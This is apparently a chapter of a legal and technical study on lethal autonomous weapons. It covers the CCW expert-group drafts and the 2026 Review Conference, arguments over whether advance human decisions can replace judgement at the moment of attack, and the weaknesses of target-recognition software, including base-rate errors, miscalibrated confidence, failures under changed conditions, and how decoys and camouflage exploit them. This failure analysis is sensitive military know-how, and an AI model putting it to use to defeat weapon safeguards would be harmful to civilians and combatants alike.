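The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) drafted elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contained most of the ICRC's restrictions in some form, but not the ban on weapons that target people.

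| Clause | Content | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| III.2 | Forbids use if nobody can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects in attack as the law requires | How certain the commander must be |
| III.7B | Those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the effects, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The size of each limit |
| III.7C | The system should not significantly change its mission parameters without a person, including through learning during the mission | What counts as significant |
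| III.7D | People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it | Whether anyone has to supervise |
| III.7E | States should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects" | What a military object is |
| IV.4 | States should ensure that people understand capabilities and limitations, through testing with realistic simulations and through training for operators and the chain of command | How well they must understand, and who checks |
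| IV.6 | States should prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible" | Which measures would do so |

Only the first of these clauses is a prohibition. The others describe what states "should" do, and the whole draft carried the reservation that no part of it had consensus until every part did.

The clause on understanding matters most for training, because the duty in Additional Protocol I to instruct soldiers covers only the law. The draft would also have covered the weapon, and a separate clause called for states to train personnel in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do "in the anticipated circumstances of their use". An officer about to use a system in fog would need to know how it performs in fog, and a general course on artificial intelligence would not be enough.

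The clause on automation bias is weaker because it does not mention workload, time to decide or practice with faulty outputs, all of which a military would have to consider if it took the clause seriously. The clause would apply to a supervisor watching a screen and deciding whether to intervene, and arguably to staff who accept a manufacturer's test results without question.

### From the December draft to the September report

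An earlier draft asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The December draft omitted this. Human Rights Watch urged states to restore it, arguing that human control means little without it.

The wording had returned by July 2026, when the chair circulated a draft report. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed this. But the July draft no longer restricted the weapons' targets. The ICRC had understood "military objects" in the December draft to mean military objectives by nature, and it proposed a new clause to make this explicit. It also asked for a ban on weapons that target people.

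States argued over the predictability clause in the final week of talks, which began on 31 August. The United Nations' transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), produced by speech-recognition software, gives a good idea of the disagreement. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with such technology, called the clause "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user wants a reliable weapon. Singapore and Australia wanted to add "adequately" or a similar qualifier. The United Kingdom objected that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have technical meanings but no distinct legal ones, and proposed dropping "traceable" because it overlaps with "explainable".

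Mexico's delegate wanted tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Australia's wanted the word "realistic" attached to simulations. The British delegate suggested that states run simulations only when necessary, because other methods might establish how a weapon will perform. This suggestion is reasonable for a simple radar-seeking munition but riskier for image-recognition software, whose errors may appear only in combinations of weather, angle and camouflage that nobody has thought to test.

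On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he kept the disputed terms and added an explanation of what they required. He also changed the duty to understand the weapon. Since understanding is difficult to ensure, he said, states would instead ensure that people *can* understand it. This change could matter a great deal for commanders, because a state might satisfy the new wording by providing a clear manual, even if the commander has never read it.

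The chair also removed a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall", and "should" risked weakening existing duties. Switzerland called the result a minimum and warned against further cuts.

States adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, after more cuts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version no longer required predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The following week, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair's summary of the adopted elements at that meeting included control and human judgement, accountability,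 and a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. He did not mention any restriction to military objectives by nature.

The negotiators made more progress on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The adopted report describes a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by the person operating it. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained before adoption how this description applies to groups of targets. A weapon that strikes within a particular enemy formation may fall outside the description if the people planning the attack have identified that formation, but a system is still covered if they have specified only a class of objects and it picks targets from that class.

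Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" could still cover sensors and analytical software that only might contribute to a strike. Any future limits would then apply to networks whose membership changes from hour to hour, and a commander may struggle to tell which system they cover.

### The Review Conference and the states that object

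Support for new rules grew while the draft text got weaker. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The last figure is not directly comparable with the others because being open to a treaty is a weaker position than endorsing a particular text.

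The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 preparing an international instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the mandate was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on the last day, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference had been removed. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

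The states that resist do so for somewhat different reasons. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia sees no convincing case for further restrictions. It argues that existing law already applies fully, that each state should choose its own methods of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

Türkiye mainly objects to being bound by new rules. It accepted the September report only on the understanding that the report created no new obligations and was not a step towards a treaty. It also stated that control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control at every phase of use, a position compatible with an advance decision and even with much of the ICRC's package.

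China took a more neutral position in public. It welcomed the September report and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

### What fixed limits would cost

Critics say that fixed limits would forbid lawful attacks and that they would merely repeat existing law. Both objections can be true of a set of rules, but not of a single rule.

The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit adds little to Article 51, as supporters of a treaty admit. Human Rights Watch told the Geneva group that the first five paragraphs of the December draft's section on prohibitions largely reiterated existing law, and the ICRC asked for additions in August so that the text would do more than restate it. Repeating existing law can still be useful where states interpret it differently, but it achieves less when a government accepts the text and puts on record that the text changes nothing.

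The ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature would forbid some lawful attacks. It would bar a weapon from attacking civilian trucks carrying shells to the front along an empty desert road, even if the weapon could reliably identify them.

The rule on civilian presence is even stricter. The law of proportionality permits some risk to civilians, but the ICRC would bar autonomous weapons from any place where civilians or their property are present. Using Wood's small drone would break both this rule and the ban on targeting people, which would leave the commander with the deadlier bomb. Read literally, the rule could also prevent the use of an automatic gun to defend a town against rockets.

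The ICRC replies that states have used treaties to restrict weapons that have some lawful uses under general law, after weighing their military value against the risks. This is a fair answer, but with it the ICRC concedes that part of the package would be new law. The case for that part depends on evidence about commanders, because a fixed limit will stop some who would have judged correctly and is worth having if it prevents enough wrong judgements by others.

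Some of the drawbacks look avoidable. Negotiators could write an exception for defence against incoming missiles and rockets, which would protect the town at little risk to civilians. The supply truck is a harder case. A weapon that can attack trucks in an empty desert can also attack them on a road full of refugees, and if the treaty allows trucks as targets, only the commander's choice of time and place prevents its use there.

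## View three: no advance decision can replace judgement at the moment of attack

People who hold the third view think the law requires someone to judge, at the moment of attack, whether the particular person or object is a lawful target, and that an earlier decision cannot replace this judgement. They see the main defect of autonomous weapons as the fact that nobody makes this judgement when the weapon strikes, and they think neither a trained commander nor a treaty limit on time and place removes that defect.

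Suppose a commander activates a weapon at six in the morning to attack armed men along a front line. At twenty to ten it finds one. He was unhurt and shooting at six, but now he has a bullet in the thigh and his rifle is lying beside him. Attacking him is illegal if the wound leaves him unable to defend himself and he does nothing hostile. Training could have taught the commander how often the software mistakes a crutch for a rifle, but nothing about this man's wound, which did not exist yet. Self-restraint would not have helped much either, because the commander could have held the weapon back but, once it was released, could no longer spare one man and attack the next.

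### War as a form of government

*The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) makes the most developed legal case for this view. Lieblich presented it to the Geneva experts in April 2016, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (Lieblich, 2016).

Lieblich and Benvenisti were dissatisfied with the usual objections to autonomous weapons. When critics say that machines will kill too many civilians, supporters can answer that better machines are coming. Critics who consider killing by machine wrong whatever the results have to accept extra deaths to keep machines out, and they seldom explain what dignity or due process means in a war. Lieblich and Benvenisti turn instead to administrative law, the rules on how officials use their powers. Their argument has four premises.

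1. In most modern wars, a state exercises power over individuals, much as a government does.
2. Officials with such power must consider each case on its merits. They may not bind their discretion, meaning commit themselves beforehand to a decision whatever the circumstances turn out to be.
3. The law of war contains a similar duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which Lieblich reads as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing.
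4. An autonomous weapon follows rules that people set beforehand, and it cannot reflect on whether those rules suit the case in front of it.

They conclude that people must make the final targeting decision whenever human lives are affected.

The first premise is the least obvious. The Lieber Code, the Union army's rules in the American Civil War, treated enemy citizens as part of the enemy and expected them to suffer the hardships of war. But Lieblich argues that most wars now set a powerful army against an armed group in a weak or failing state, where no accountable government protects civilians. On this argument, the attacker owes those civilians some of what a government owes its own people, because it decides their fate and can protect them. Lieblich also cites a 1995 European Union directive that gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by computer. If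 Europeans have that right when they apply for a loan, it is hard to justify letting a computer decide whether to kill a foreigner.

Lieblich gives two reasons for the second premise: officials show respect for people by considering their particular case, and nobody can foresee a complicated situation well enough to decide it in advance. Among other authorities, Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a British case reported in 1971. The ministry gave grants for new equipment but not for items under £25, and it turned down a company that had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords sided with the ministry, holding that a public authority may have a firm rule if it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. So the principle is less strict than a ban on deciding in advance. But an autonomous weapon can hardly meet even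 that condition, since nobody is there to listen to the man with the wounded thigh.

Schmitt and Thurnher would answer that the commander exercises discretion at launch. Lieblich replies that a commander cannot foresee exactly what a weapon will do if it is sophisticated enough to apply the law's complex standards. Programming the weapon to hold fire in difficult situations, as an advance control directive might, does not solve this problem, because recognising that a situation is difficult also takes discretion.

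This reply is less convincing for a simple weapon in a simple setting. A Phalanx is predictable, and at sea it does not need to apply complex standards. In 2016, Lieblich doubted that such settings were common enough to matter, but years of war between the Russian and Ukrainian armies have made that doubt harder to defend. The first premise is also less convincing in that war, because it would be strange to describe a Ukrainian brigade as governing the Russian soldiers attacking its trench.

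Lieblich is more tentative about soldiers, because the traditional law lets an army attack them simply for being soldiers. But that law protects soldiers who can no longer fight, so Lieblich argues that some discretion must remain even on a battlefield without civilians.

### Recognition and judgement

Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, reaches a similar conclusion. Telling civilians from combatants requires observation, recognition, and judgement based on awareness of the situation. Winter accepts that machines may already observe and recognise better than people, but finds their judgement far more limited. Winter therefore concludes that using autonomous weapons built with current technology would be unlawful.

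A camera might spot a man with a rifle on a hillside more reliably than a tired soldier with binoculars, but the man could be a fighter or a shepherd guarding his flock. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so what he is doing, and why, matters more than the rifle. Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argued in a briefing paper for the Geneva experts that military rules differ from the rules in a computer program because soldiers always have to interpret them in a specific situation.

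Winter's "current" technology was that of 2020. AI models have since become much better at reasoning about unfamiliar situations, so the conclusion does not automatically hold in 2026. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) warned against basing a ban on the technology of the day: "What if technology improves?" However, the best models run in data centres, and a small munition may have to rely on a much simpler onboard program if the enemy jams its radio link.

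*Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Human Rights Law Review*, avoids this problem by opposing autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. A sniper who sees an enemy conscript eating breakfast alone may shoot or hold fire. The article treats this human capacity to show more restraint than the law requires as central to how law restrains war. A commander could write some mercy into an advance instruction, such as sparing soldiers who are running away, but only for situations the commander had foreseen.

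### Surrendering and wounded soldiers

Surrender is the hardest case for an advance decision, because it can make a lawful target unlawful within seconds. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided that the person does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. It also protects people whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend themselves. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) assumes for the sake of argument that a weapon can tell military objects from civilian ones, and asks whether it could recognise surrender. Sparrow, a philosopher, makes an ethical argument and leaves the legal question to others.

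Recognising surrender is harder than finding a soldier. Sparrow suggests that a weapon might find a soldier by looking for a body-sized source of heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. It would then have to detect that the person has dropped the firearm, left cover and raised both hands. Software has become better at this since 2015. But the signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so Sparrow thinks the weapon has to recognise what the soldier intends. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and submit to the enemy. They also intend the enemy to see this, and they intend their signal to be so clear that it would be unreasonable to miss it.

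Some soldiers pretend to surrender, which is illegal. If the weapon spared everyone who raised their hands, enemy troops could raise theirs whenever it came near and start fighting again when it left.

How reliably the weapon must recognise surrender depends on the purpose of the rule against attacking soldiers who surrender. If the purpose is to save lives, the weapon need only recognise surrender as often as real soldiers do. If each surrendering soldier has a right to protection, Sparrow argues, the weapon should do at least as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and perhaps be almost perfect. Sparrow does not choose between these standards, but examines four ways to avoid the problem.

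| Proposal | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Make the weapon ask a person before each attack | It cannot attack when communications fail or the battle moves too fast, and it is no longer autonomous |
| Let it attack only uncrewed systems, units that are firing, or the enemy's weapons; or give it non-lethal weapons | It loses many useful missions, enemy troops can stop firing when it is near, and disabling a gun or firing rubber bullets can still kill |
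| Have all troops carry a radio beacon that signals surrender | Many infantry and insurgents would not have one, and troops who lost theirs could not surrender to the weapon |
| Use it only where surrender is easy to recognise or does not arise | It can fight only in some kinds of warfare |

Sparrow thinks the last proposal is the most promising. A tank crew that surrenders typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag, and ships use flags and lights. Software might recognise all of these signals, but air combat has no widely agreed way to surrender.

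The ICRC is more pessimistic about weapons that target people. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which they would not put civilians and wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It adds that using them might violate the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

Sparrow does not require every autonomous weapon to recognise surrender. If a weapon is on a "tight leash", the person launching it can see the few possible targets and check that none is surrendering, and the weapon strikes soon afterwards. Sparrow compares this to firing a torpedo, which may run for up to forty minutes. If the crew of the target ship surrenders during that time, their deaths are a tragedy but not a war crime.

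A weapon on a "long leash", such as an undersea drone that hunts all military ships in a wide area, is more troubling. The person who launches it may know that few crews will surrender, and so judge the risk of attacking one that does acceptable. Sparrow doubts that this calculation is a reasonable precaution if the duty to take precautions is owed to each person whose life is at stake. The drone may also violate the ban on denying quarter, depending on whether the ban requires armies to preserve the chance to surrender or only forbids them to deny it deliberately.

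### What the campaigners ask for

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) set out the coalition's demands in August, three months before the Review Conference. The coalition wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, with a time limit of one year. It wanted the treaty to prohibit weapons that target people and to secure meaningful human control over the use of force. It also worried that delegates were talking so much about compliance with the law that they might forget the broader reasons for human control.

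It also pointed to a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any state can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of parties agree, a conference open to all states negotiates it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned on 12 November that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The conference decided on two more years of preparation.

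Campaigners ask for less than the third view might suggest. The treaty that Human Rights Watch (2021) outlined would ban systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with rules to keep them under control. In practice this is close to the ICRC's package, though campaigners care about human control for its own sake as well as for legal compliance.

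JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that humanity was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people. On 3 December, less than two weeks after the conference ended, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, urged states to return to a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

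The clause the ICRC proposed in August would ban weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or that use a target profile representing a person. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines a mine in similar words. Some of the reasons for the ICRC's proposed ban are unrelated to battle. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary, and armed groups or terrorists might acquire them.

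### Shells and cruise missiles

The main objection to the third view is that armies already use many weapons that nobody can call back. A shell may be in the air for a minute and a cruise missile for more than an hour. In that time soldiers can surrender, or a school bus can stop outside the target. If the law required a judgement at the moment of impact, both weapons would be illegal, and hardly anyone believes they are.

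Lieblich answers that the delay between firing and impact is usually too short for circumstances to change, and that a shell simply follows the laws of physics, with no pretence of discretion. This answer works for bullets and most shells, but not for a cruise missile on a long flight or for Sparrow's torpedo.

A better reply is that the user of a cruise missile has chosen the target. Someone studied it, decided that it was lawful to attack and weighed the likely harm to civilians, though that judgement may be out of date when the missile arrives. An artillery commander has at least chosen a place where there is evidence of enemy troops. When an autonomous weapon searches for any member of a class of targets, nobody has judged the particular object it strikes.

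This distinction is real, but it changes the third view. If an hour-old judgement about a building is enough, the law requires judgement about the particular target, but not at the moment of attack. Even that is too strict for artillery, because gunners who shell a wood need only choose the place, not assess each soldier in it. The user of a Harpy also chooses a place, though a much larger one and for longer. That is a difference in area and time, and limits on both are already part of the second view.

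Mines can explode long after they are laid, and the commander does not know who the victim will be, so Lieblich accepts that the argument may rule out mines too. A sensible commander at least knows that a mine cannot exercise judgement and uses it cautiously, but may be tempted to leave decisions to a weapon that seems intelligent.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the arguments that rest on machines not being human, including the claim that a decision to kill requires a person who can suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. The third view does tend to compare a machine with a person who has time to look and think. But a frightened soldier with two seconds to decide may exercise very little judgement, and a prejudiced soldier may judge badly.

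### Missiles and warships

Incoming missiles raise few of these problems. Nobody is aboard to surrender, and Lieblich's conclusion covers only decisions that affect human lives. The users of a Phalanx would still have to make sure it does not mistake an airliner for a missile.

A warship is different because it has a crew. Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument, taken strictly, requires a person to make the final decision to attack it. Sparrow would accept a launch against ships already under observation, but would want a drone that hunts over a wide area to recognise a ship's signals of surrender.

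The proposed ban on weapons that target people would allow both, because the target profile represents a ship. A warship stays military throughout the operation, but its crew can surrender as quickly as infantry can. The patrol boat that fires on a corvette that has lowered its flag would not violate the ban, even though it kills people who have stopped fighting.

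## How much a commander can know about target recognition

Under the first view, a commander may decide in advance only if the commander knows how the weapon behaves. The second view would ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict. Both depend on how well anyone can predict what recognition software will do where nobody has tested it.

Researchers published several experiments on target recognition in 2025 and 2026. The experiments used research datasets, not fielded weapons, and armies may have better software and many more pictures of enemy vehicles, so the scores do not describe any weapon in service. But they indicate which changes cause problems and how little warning a user may get.

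### What the sensors measure

A camera records reflected light. It captures fine detail but needs daylight and clear air. A thermal infrared sensor records the heat that objects give off, so it also works in the dark. It needs a difference in temperature between a vehicle and its background, and weather can reduce that difference (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, *YOLOatr*, 2025). At long range, a vehicle fills only a few pixels, and a tank starts to look much like a truck. According to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), the complicated shapes of buildings interfere with detection in towns, and changing vegetation interferes with it in the countryside.

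Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwaves from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud, but the image looks little like a photograph. Corners and flat metal surfaces show up as bright points. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a fairly small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle dominate the image. As a result, images of the same vehicle model vary more, and different models become harder to tell apart.

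### Templates, networks and thresholds

Older recognition software relies on template matching. Engineers store reference patterns for each type of vehicle, usually seen from many directions. The software compares each part of a new image with these patterns and calculates how similar they are. The Harpy compares radio signals in much the same way. An engineer can inspect the stored patterns, but they match a vehicle poorly once its crew turns the turret, straps on fuel drums or parks half behind a barn.

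A deep-learning network learns its patterns from thousands of labelled pictures instead of having engineers write them. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs agree with the labels. Safdar and colleagues' detector is small, with about 7.1 million of these numbers, and processes a picture in 4.5 milliseconds. Networks recognise vehicles with turned turrets more reliably if the training pictures include some. However, a network can also learn to rely on anything else in the pictures that correlates with the labels, such as the field where a vehicle was parked.

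Both methods produce a score, and the software reports a target if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more targets. A commander therefore learns very little from a manufacturer's claim that a system finds 95 per cent of tanks unless the manufacturer also gives the false alarm rate at the same threshold. Whoever sets the threshold is also choosing how much risk to put on civilians, even if that person is an engineer who thinks of it as tuning.

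A weapon can also strike the wrong thing when its software works perfectly, because its target profile covers more than the intended targets. *Target profiles*, a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes for the British non-profit Article 36, gives the example of an anti-vehicle mine that reacts to anything pressing on it with more than 150 kilograms, whether a bus or a tank. Similarly, a munition that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines in general will strike civilian cars without any recognition error. A narrower profile avoids this but misses more real targets. With a crude profile, the commander has to control the place of use more strictly.

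### Why tanks must be common enough

Suppose a system has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. A commander might conclude that an alarm is almost certainly a tank. Whether that is true depends on how many of the vehicles in the area are tanks:

**share of alarms that are real = (D × p) ÷ (D × p + F × (1 − p))**

D is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, and p is the share of vehicles that are tanks. The table applies the formula to 10,000 vehicles in two areas.

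| | Half the vehicles are tanks | One vehicle in a hundred is a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 5,000 | 100 |
| Tanks that trigger an alarm (95%) | 4,750 | 95 |
| Other vehicles | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Other vehicles that trigger an alarm (2%) | 100 | 198 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 98% | 32% |

The software is equally good at telling tanks from other vehicles in both areas. In the second, about two alarms in three are false because there are so many other vehicles it can mistake for tanks. A weapon that fired at every alarm there would mostly hit other vehicles.

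To make 95 per cent of the alarms in the second area real, engineers would have to reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.05 per cent, or one vehicle in 2,000. They could also raise the threshold. If that lowered the detection rate to 70 per cent and the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, about 88 per cent of the alarms would be real, but the weapon would miss 30 of the 100 tanks. The commander could instead pick a place with more tanks and less traffic. With the original software, 94 per cent of alarms are real if one vehicle in four is a tank.

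So a commander who knows both error rates still needs an estimate of the traffic, which no manufacturer can supply. The commander should also ask what the 2 per cent refers to. If the testers used only cars and buses, the figure does not cover bulldozers. Some engineers instead count false alarms per square kilometre or per hour, because a shed or a rock can also trigger one.

### What a clean test proves

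Suppose testers show the system 300 vehicles that are not tanks, and it raises no alarm. Its false alarm rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *e*, the probability of no false alarms in 300 independent trials is (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *e* is 1 per cent. The testers can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the false alarm rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

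When a system completes a set of trials without an error, the upper limit on its error rate is approximately three divided by the number of trials. Showing that the false alarm rate is below one in 2,000, as the second area requires, would take about 6,000 trials without an error. One error in 300 trials raises the upper limit from about 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

The trials have to be independent, but recognition data often are not. In the US Army's infrared videos that Safdar and colleagues used, each vehicle drives in a circle for a minute while the camera takes 30 pictures a second. The resulting 1,800 pictures show one vehicle on one occasion, and neighbouring pictures are nearly identical, so a tester who counts them as 1,800 trials will be far too confident in the result.

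A test result covers only the conditions tested. Three kinds of weather, day and night, four distances and four types of terrain make 96 combinations, so testers would need 28,800 trials to run 300 for each. They can run fewer if they assume that performance changes gradually from one condition to the next, and simulation can fill some of the gaps, but performance can also fall abruptly.

### What happens when conditions change

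Safdar and colleagues trained their infrared detector on four vehicles, two military and two civilian, at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres in a desert. They scored it by mean average precision, which rises as a detector finds more objects and falls as it makes more false detections, averaged over the types of object. The detector scored 99.6 per cent at the distances used in training and 37.7 per cent at 3 kilometres.

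The score fell unevenly, to 62.2 per cent for the T-72 tank but only 16.3 per cent for the pickup truck, perhaps because a tank is bigger and hotter. About 30 per cent of the detections labelled T-72 were wrong, even though T-72s made up roughly a quarter of the vehicles. The share of wrong labels would be higher where tanks are rarer. A newer detector might do better, since this one builds on a design from 2020. Even so, a user who had seen only the first score would hardly expect another 500 metres to lower it so much.

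Radar recognition also becomes less accurate when the scenery or viewing angle changes. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from China's National University of Defense Technology, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. When training and test conditions were alike, the best method identified the vehicle correctly 96.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained ten methods on open ground and tested them in a city, a factory area and woodland. Accuracy fell to between 12.9 and 33.6 per cent. When they trained the methods with the radar looking down at 15 degrees and tested them at 60 degrees, accuracy was between 8.1 and 21.3 per cent.

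Some changes reduced accuracy much less. When Liu and colleagues switched to a different radar frequency band, the best method still got 89.2 per cent right. An officer with no technical advice could easily misjudge which change is dangerous, because a new radar band sounds more serious than a different piece of ground.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, investigated why the scenery matters so much. MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten military vehicles from the 1990s, has long been the standard test for radar recognition, and modern networks score about 99 per cent on it. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every training and test image, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, evidently by using the ground around it.

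The newer Chinese dataset has the same weakness. With the vehicle removed from the images, the network still scored 63.3 per cent, although guessing among 40 types would give 2.5 per cent. Relying on the background reduced accuracy in unfamiliar scenes, where a network that saw the whole picture was right 22.8 per cent of the time and one that saw only the vehicle was right 30.8 per cent. Training on more radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya also tested a model that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background even more and scored 16.8 per cent on whole pictures in unfamiliar scenes.

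Shaya's last experiment tested what happens when an army's reference library has pictures of most vehicles from the angle at which its radar will look, but pictures of a few vehicles only from another angle. In the most extreme version, with a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised 9 per cent of the pictures of those few vehicles, compared with 22.4 per cent when every vehicle lacked pictures from the right angle. It misidentified nearly 90 per cent as one of the vehicles that the library did show from the right angle.

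This is worrying because armies have more reason to collect pictures of enemy tanks than of local farm trucks. If the same thing happens in a weapon, it may label a farm truck as a tank. The well-covered vehicles in Shaya's test scored 68.6 per cent, so the system would still seem to work tolerably at that angle. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted only the network's labels and did not measure its confidence.

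Shaya suggests a simple safeguard based on the radar's angle, which the crew always knows. The software can check how far that angle is from the angle of the nearest library picture of each candidate vehicle and refer doubtful cases to an analyst. An autonomous weapon without a radio link could hold fire instead. The check would catch an unfamiliar angle but not an unfamiliar kind of ground.

For ordinary cameras, the best recent military test is *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from several European institutes and arms companies filmed tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people in France and Norway, in rain and snow and partly behind trees. They then tested eight families of detectors trained only on civilian pictures. The software had to report only "person" or "vehicle",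 which made the task easier. The best average precision was 29.3 per cent, and all the detectors performed poorly on small objects seen from the air.

That result makes the software look worse than it is, because some detections lost marks only for leaving the tank's gun barrel outside the box, which would make no difference to a soldier. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training pictures, not that the task is impossible. They also mention vision-language models, which combine pictures with text, as an underexplored option. The larger general models of 2026 may well handle unfamiliar scenes better, although Shaya's early tests of such models on radar images were discouraging.

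### When confidence scores mislead

If a weapon's confidence score fell whenever the weapon was likely to be wrong, its users could set a high threshold and it would hold fire in unfamiliar conditions. A weapon would need a signal like this to follow an advance control directive that requires it to hold fire in any situation the directive does not cover.

That works only if the scores are calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a calibrated detector as one whose scores match the probability that its detections are correct, so that about 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 are right. Many networks do not meet this standard even in familiar conditions. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a paper on detecting people in infrared images, cites the finding by Guo and colleagues that deep networks are systematically overconfident.

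Engineers can often correct the scores afterwards. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled pictures. But those pictures must resemble the images the system will later process. An army that has no labelled pictures from a new area cannot correct the scores there, and it may not notice that they are wrong.

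*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy in recognizing images of digits. The gap was about 1.5 percentage points on the kinds of image used in training and 16.2 points on a new kind. The size of the gap does not carry over from digits to weapons, but *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also describes changed conditions as a serious problem for calibrating radar recognition, especially when there is little training data.

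In 2021, the US Air Force described an experimental target recognition system that was confident but mostly wrong. Engineers have since replaced the software of that time, so the episode does not show how accurate current systems are. A commander should still ask where the developers checked the confidence scores, because a score of 0.9 that meant a 90 per cent chance of being correct in the test area may not mean the same in the area of operations.

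### Camouflage, decoys and printed patterns

Unlike the weather, an enemy changes the conditions on purpose. Camouflage makes real targets harder to recognise, and it is lawful, so commanders have to expect it. Decoys are worthless objects made to fit the target profile. An inflatable tank has the right shape, and a heater inside it can supply the right temperature. Camouflage mostly protects the enemy's own vehicles, whereas a decoy attracts a strike to a place the enemy chooses, which may be next to a farmhouse.

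In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) studied camouflage on military vehicles in close-up photographs. The vehicles mostly remained easy to see, but the detector had trouble telling similar types apart when branches or nets covered the details. Real pictures of camouflaged vehicles are scarce, so the researchers used image generators to add camouflage to ordinary training pictures.

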